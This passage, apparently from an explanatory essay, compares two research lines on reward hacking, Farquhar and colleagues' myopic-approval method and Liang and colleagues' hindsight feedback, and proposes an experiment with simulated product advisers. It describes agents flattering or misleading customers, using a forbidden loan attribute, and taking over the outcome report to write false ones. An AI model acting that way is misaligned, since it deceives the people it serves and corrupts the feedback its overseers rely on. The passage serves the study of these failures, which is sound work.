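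Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering or misleading a customer in one conversation is a single-step hack. They would rather prevent such hacks with better tools for judging each step, because feedback on outcomes gives an agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes. Their example is the frozen model in the loan environment, where hacking returned as soon as approval depended on what happened next.

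Each side concedes something to the other. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the person giving approval, and that the method can't eliminate flattery. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects in multi-stage processes, where multi-step hacks occur.

The experiments had different results partly because they had different flaws. In the shopping task, the customer's forecast was easy to corrupt, but the outcome measure was sound because a television either has the required resolution or doesn't, so hindsight helped. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded use of the forbidden attribute, while the overseer's judgment of the summary did no harm, so foresight helped. Neither result shows which method is better when an agent can corrupt both the forecast and the outcome measure.

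An experiment to separate them would need a task with both weaknesses. Suppose an adviser talks to the same customer twice. In the first conversation, it can exaggerate what a product does, which sways the immediate rating. It can also persuade the customer to let it write the report on how the purchase turned out, and in the second conversation it can write a false one. Researchers would train three groups of advisers, each on one kind of feedback:

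- The rater judges each conversation at once, knowing only what the customer knows.
- The rater judges each conversation at once and can look up the facts about the products.
- The rater judges after reading the report on the purchase.

They would measure the customer's true benefit separately and never use it in training. If Liang and colleagues are right about the main danger, advisers in the first group will exaggerate most. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, advisers in the third group will learn to take control of the report. The second group matters most for choosing between the methods because its raters have better facts but see no outcomes. If its advisers neither exaggerate nor seek control of the report, raters need information more than hindsight, at least when the relevant facts exist at the time of rating. A second version of the task, in which the product's quality becomes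 known only with use, would test whether foresight is still enough when those facts don't yet exist.
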